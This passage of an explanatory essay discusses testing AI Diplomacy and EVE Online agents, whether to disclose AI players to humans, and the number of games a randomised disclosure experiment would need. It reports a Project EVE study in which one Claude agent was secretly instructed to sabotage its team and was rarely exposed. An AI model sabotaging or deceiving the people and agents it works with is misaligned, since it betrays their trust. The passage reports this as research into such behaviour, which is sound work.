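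The same simulations gave more consistent results for planning. When the team replaced the part of Cicero that estimates the value of a position with a version trained only on human games, Cicero's score fell by about six points against either set of opponents. Simulated players seem useful for testing moves, because the rules determine most of what follows, but poor at judging messages, whose effect depends entirely on the reader.

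### Recent tests that keep real players out

In its 2026 Project EVE experiments, Anthropic had its AI model Claude trade in a simulation of EVE Online, a space game with a large player-run economy. Dutchcowboys' *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden* explains that the researchers replayed players' old buy and sell orders instead of using live players, so Claude's trades could not affect real people. Over nine simulated two-week periods, Claude Fable 5 earned an average return of 43%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 4%.

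No player lost money to a hidden machine, and the researchers could give every model the same market. But old orders don't change when a new trader joins. Claude did best by buying cheaply and reselling at a small margin, and rivals in a live market would probably adjust their prices in response. The test is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what any of them would earn among people.

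Another part of Project EVE hid a saboteur's identity from AI agents instead of people. Four Claude agents worked as a team in a related game, EVE Frontier, and the researchers secretly instructed one of them to sabotage the mission. The other three knew that there might be a saboteur but not who it was, much as Diplodocus's opponents knew that one player was a program but not which one. The three agents almost never exposed the saboteur, and they generally kept trusting what their teammates told them.

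At least some of the people in silent Diplomacy reacted to a similar warning by looking for someone to target. The two situations differ in many ways, but the contrast is a reason not to use AI agents to estimate how an announcement would change people's behaviour, because the agents might react much more calmly than people would.

Google DeepMind is also testing AI in an offline version of EVE Online, according to *DeepMind using an offline EVE Online sandbox* (Smith, 2026). Like Anthropic's simulator, the offline version lets the company run long tests without putting undeclared programs among paying players.

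Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal knew that machines would bargain for them. MPost's *AI Vs AI In The Marketplace* describes how 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for them for a week. The researchers ran parallel versions of the market with stronger and weaker models. The stronger models got better prices, but the employees often didn't notice the difference.

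Testers can therefore compare two AI systems in a real market without hiding that the systems are machines. But the agents in Project Deal bargained only with each other, so the experiment did not measure how well either model would persuade a person.

### Measuring the effect of disclosure

None of these tests measures how much disclosure changes a program's score, because none runs the same program with and without disclosure among the same kind of players. A randomised experiment could measure this effect. Everyone who joined would agree beforehand that a program might play in some games, and that the organisers would announce it in only some of those. For each game with a program, the organisers would then draw lots to decide whether to name the power it was playing or say nothing until the whole experiment was over.

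The difference between the program's average scores in the two groups would be the effect of disclosure. Since chance alone decides which games get an announcement, the groups should otherwise be alike. The number of games needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference the testers want to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the program's score from game to game. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. The first is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, and the second is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

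Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points and the testers want to detect a difference of 5 points:

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 25^2}{5^2} \approx 392$$

The experiment would need about 784 games, 392 in each group, but Cicero played only 40. If its developers had told players they faced an AI in half of those games, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 22 percentage points, such as a fall from 25.8% to below 4%. Even with 40 games in each group, their chance of detecting a 5-point effect would have been only about one in seven.

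The assumed standard deviation matters a great deal, because the number of games grows with its square. Multiplying a published standard error by the square root of the number of games gives an estimate for earlier tests:

| Basis for the estimate | Standard deviation (points) | Games per group to detect 5 points | Games per group to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus tournament, DORA | 21 | 277 | 69 |
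| Assumption used above | 25 | 392 | 98 |
| Diplodocus tournament, both versions of Diplodocus | 28 | 492 | 123 |
| SearchBot on webDiplomacy | 34 | 726 | 181 |

The tournament's standard errors are rounded to whole points, so estimates based on them are rough, but 25 is a reasonable middle value for games with an early end date. SearchBot's scores varied more because its games could continue until somebody won outright and took the whole score. Testers who want to run fewer games should therefore end them early, though this leaves less time for long alliances.

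With six people in each game, 784 games would have 4,704 human seats. If the games took as long as Cicero's and the players earned what Wongkamjan and colleagues paid in 2024, wages would total about $200,000. That is a lot for an academic group but not for a large AI company. Volunteers on an existing site might play for free.

Correcting for luck could reduce the number of games needed. In DORA's thirteen games as France, such a correction cut the standard error from 12 points to 7. If it worked equally well here, 133 games per group would be enough. It may work less well, because a correction developed for two silent players could miss much of the luck in a game with seven people who negotiate.

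Testers could also record how often neighbours attack the program in the first two years, or how often they support its moves. The announcement affects these outcomes more directly than it affects the final score, so they might reveal a change in behaviour after far fewer games. They would not show whether that change lowered the program's score.

The formula treats the games as independent, but the same people would play in many of them. Someone who learned the program's style in a told game could recognise it in an untold one. The organisers could prevent this by assigning each person to one group for the whole experiment. Chance differences between the groups' players would then affect the result more, so the organisers would need more people and probably more games.

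The hardest problem is that people who have agreed to face a possible machine are more suspicious than Cicero's opponents were. If every game played without an announcement included a program, a player who worked this out would be as suspicious as the players in the Diplodocus tournament. Adding an equal number (392) of unannounced games with only human players would halve the chance that each opponent was the machine, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12. Adding more would lower the chance further.

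Some suspicion would remain, so the experiment would probably underestimate the difference between identifying the machine and concealing it completely. Anyone planning such a test could still use it to learn how much the score changes when testers identify the machine to people who already know that one might be playing. If the change were small, testers would have little reason to conceal which player was the machine.
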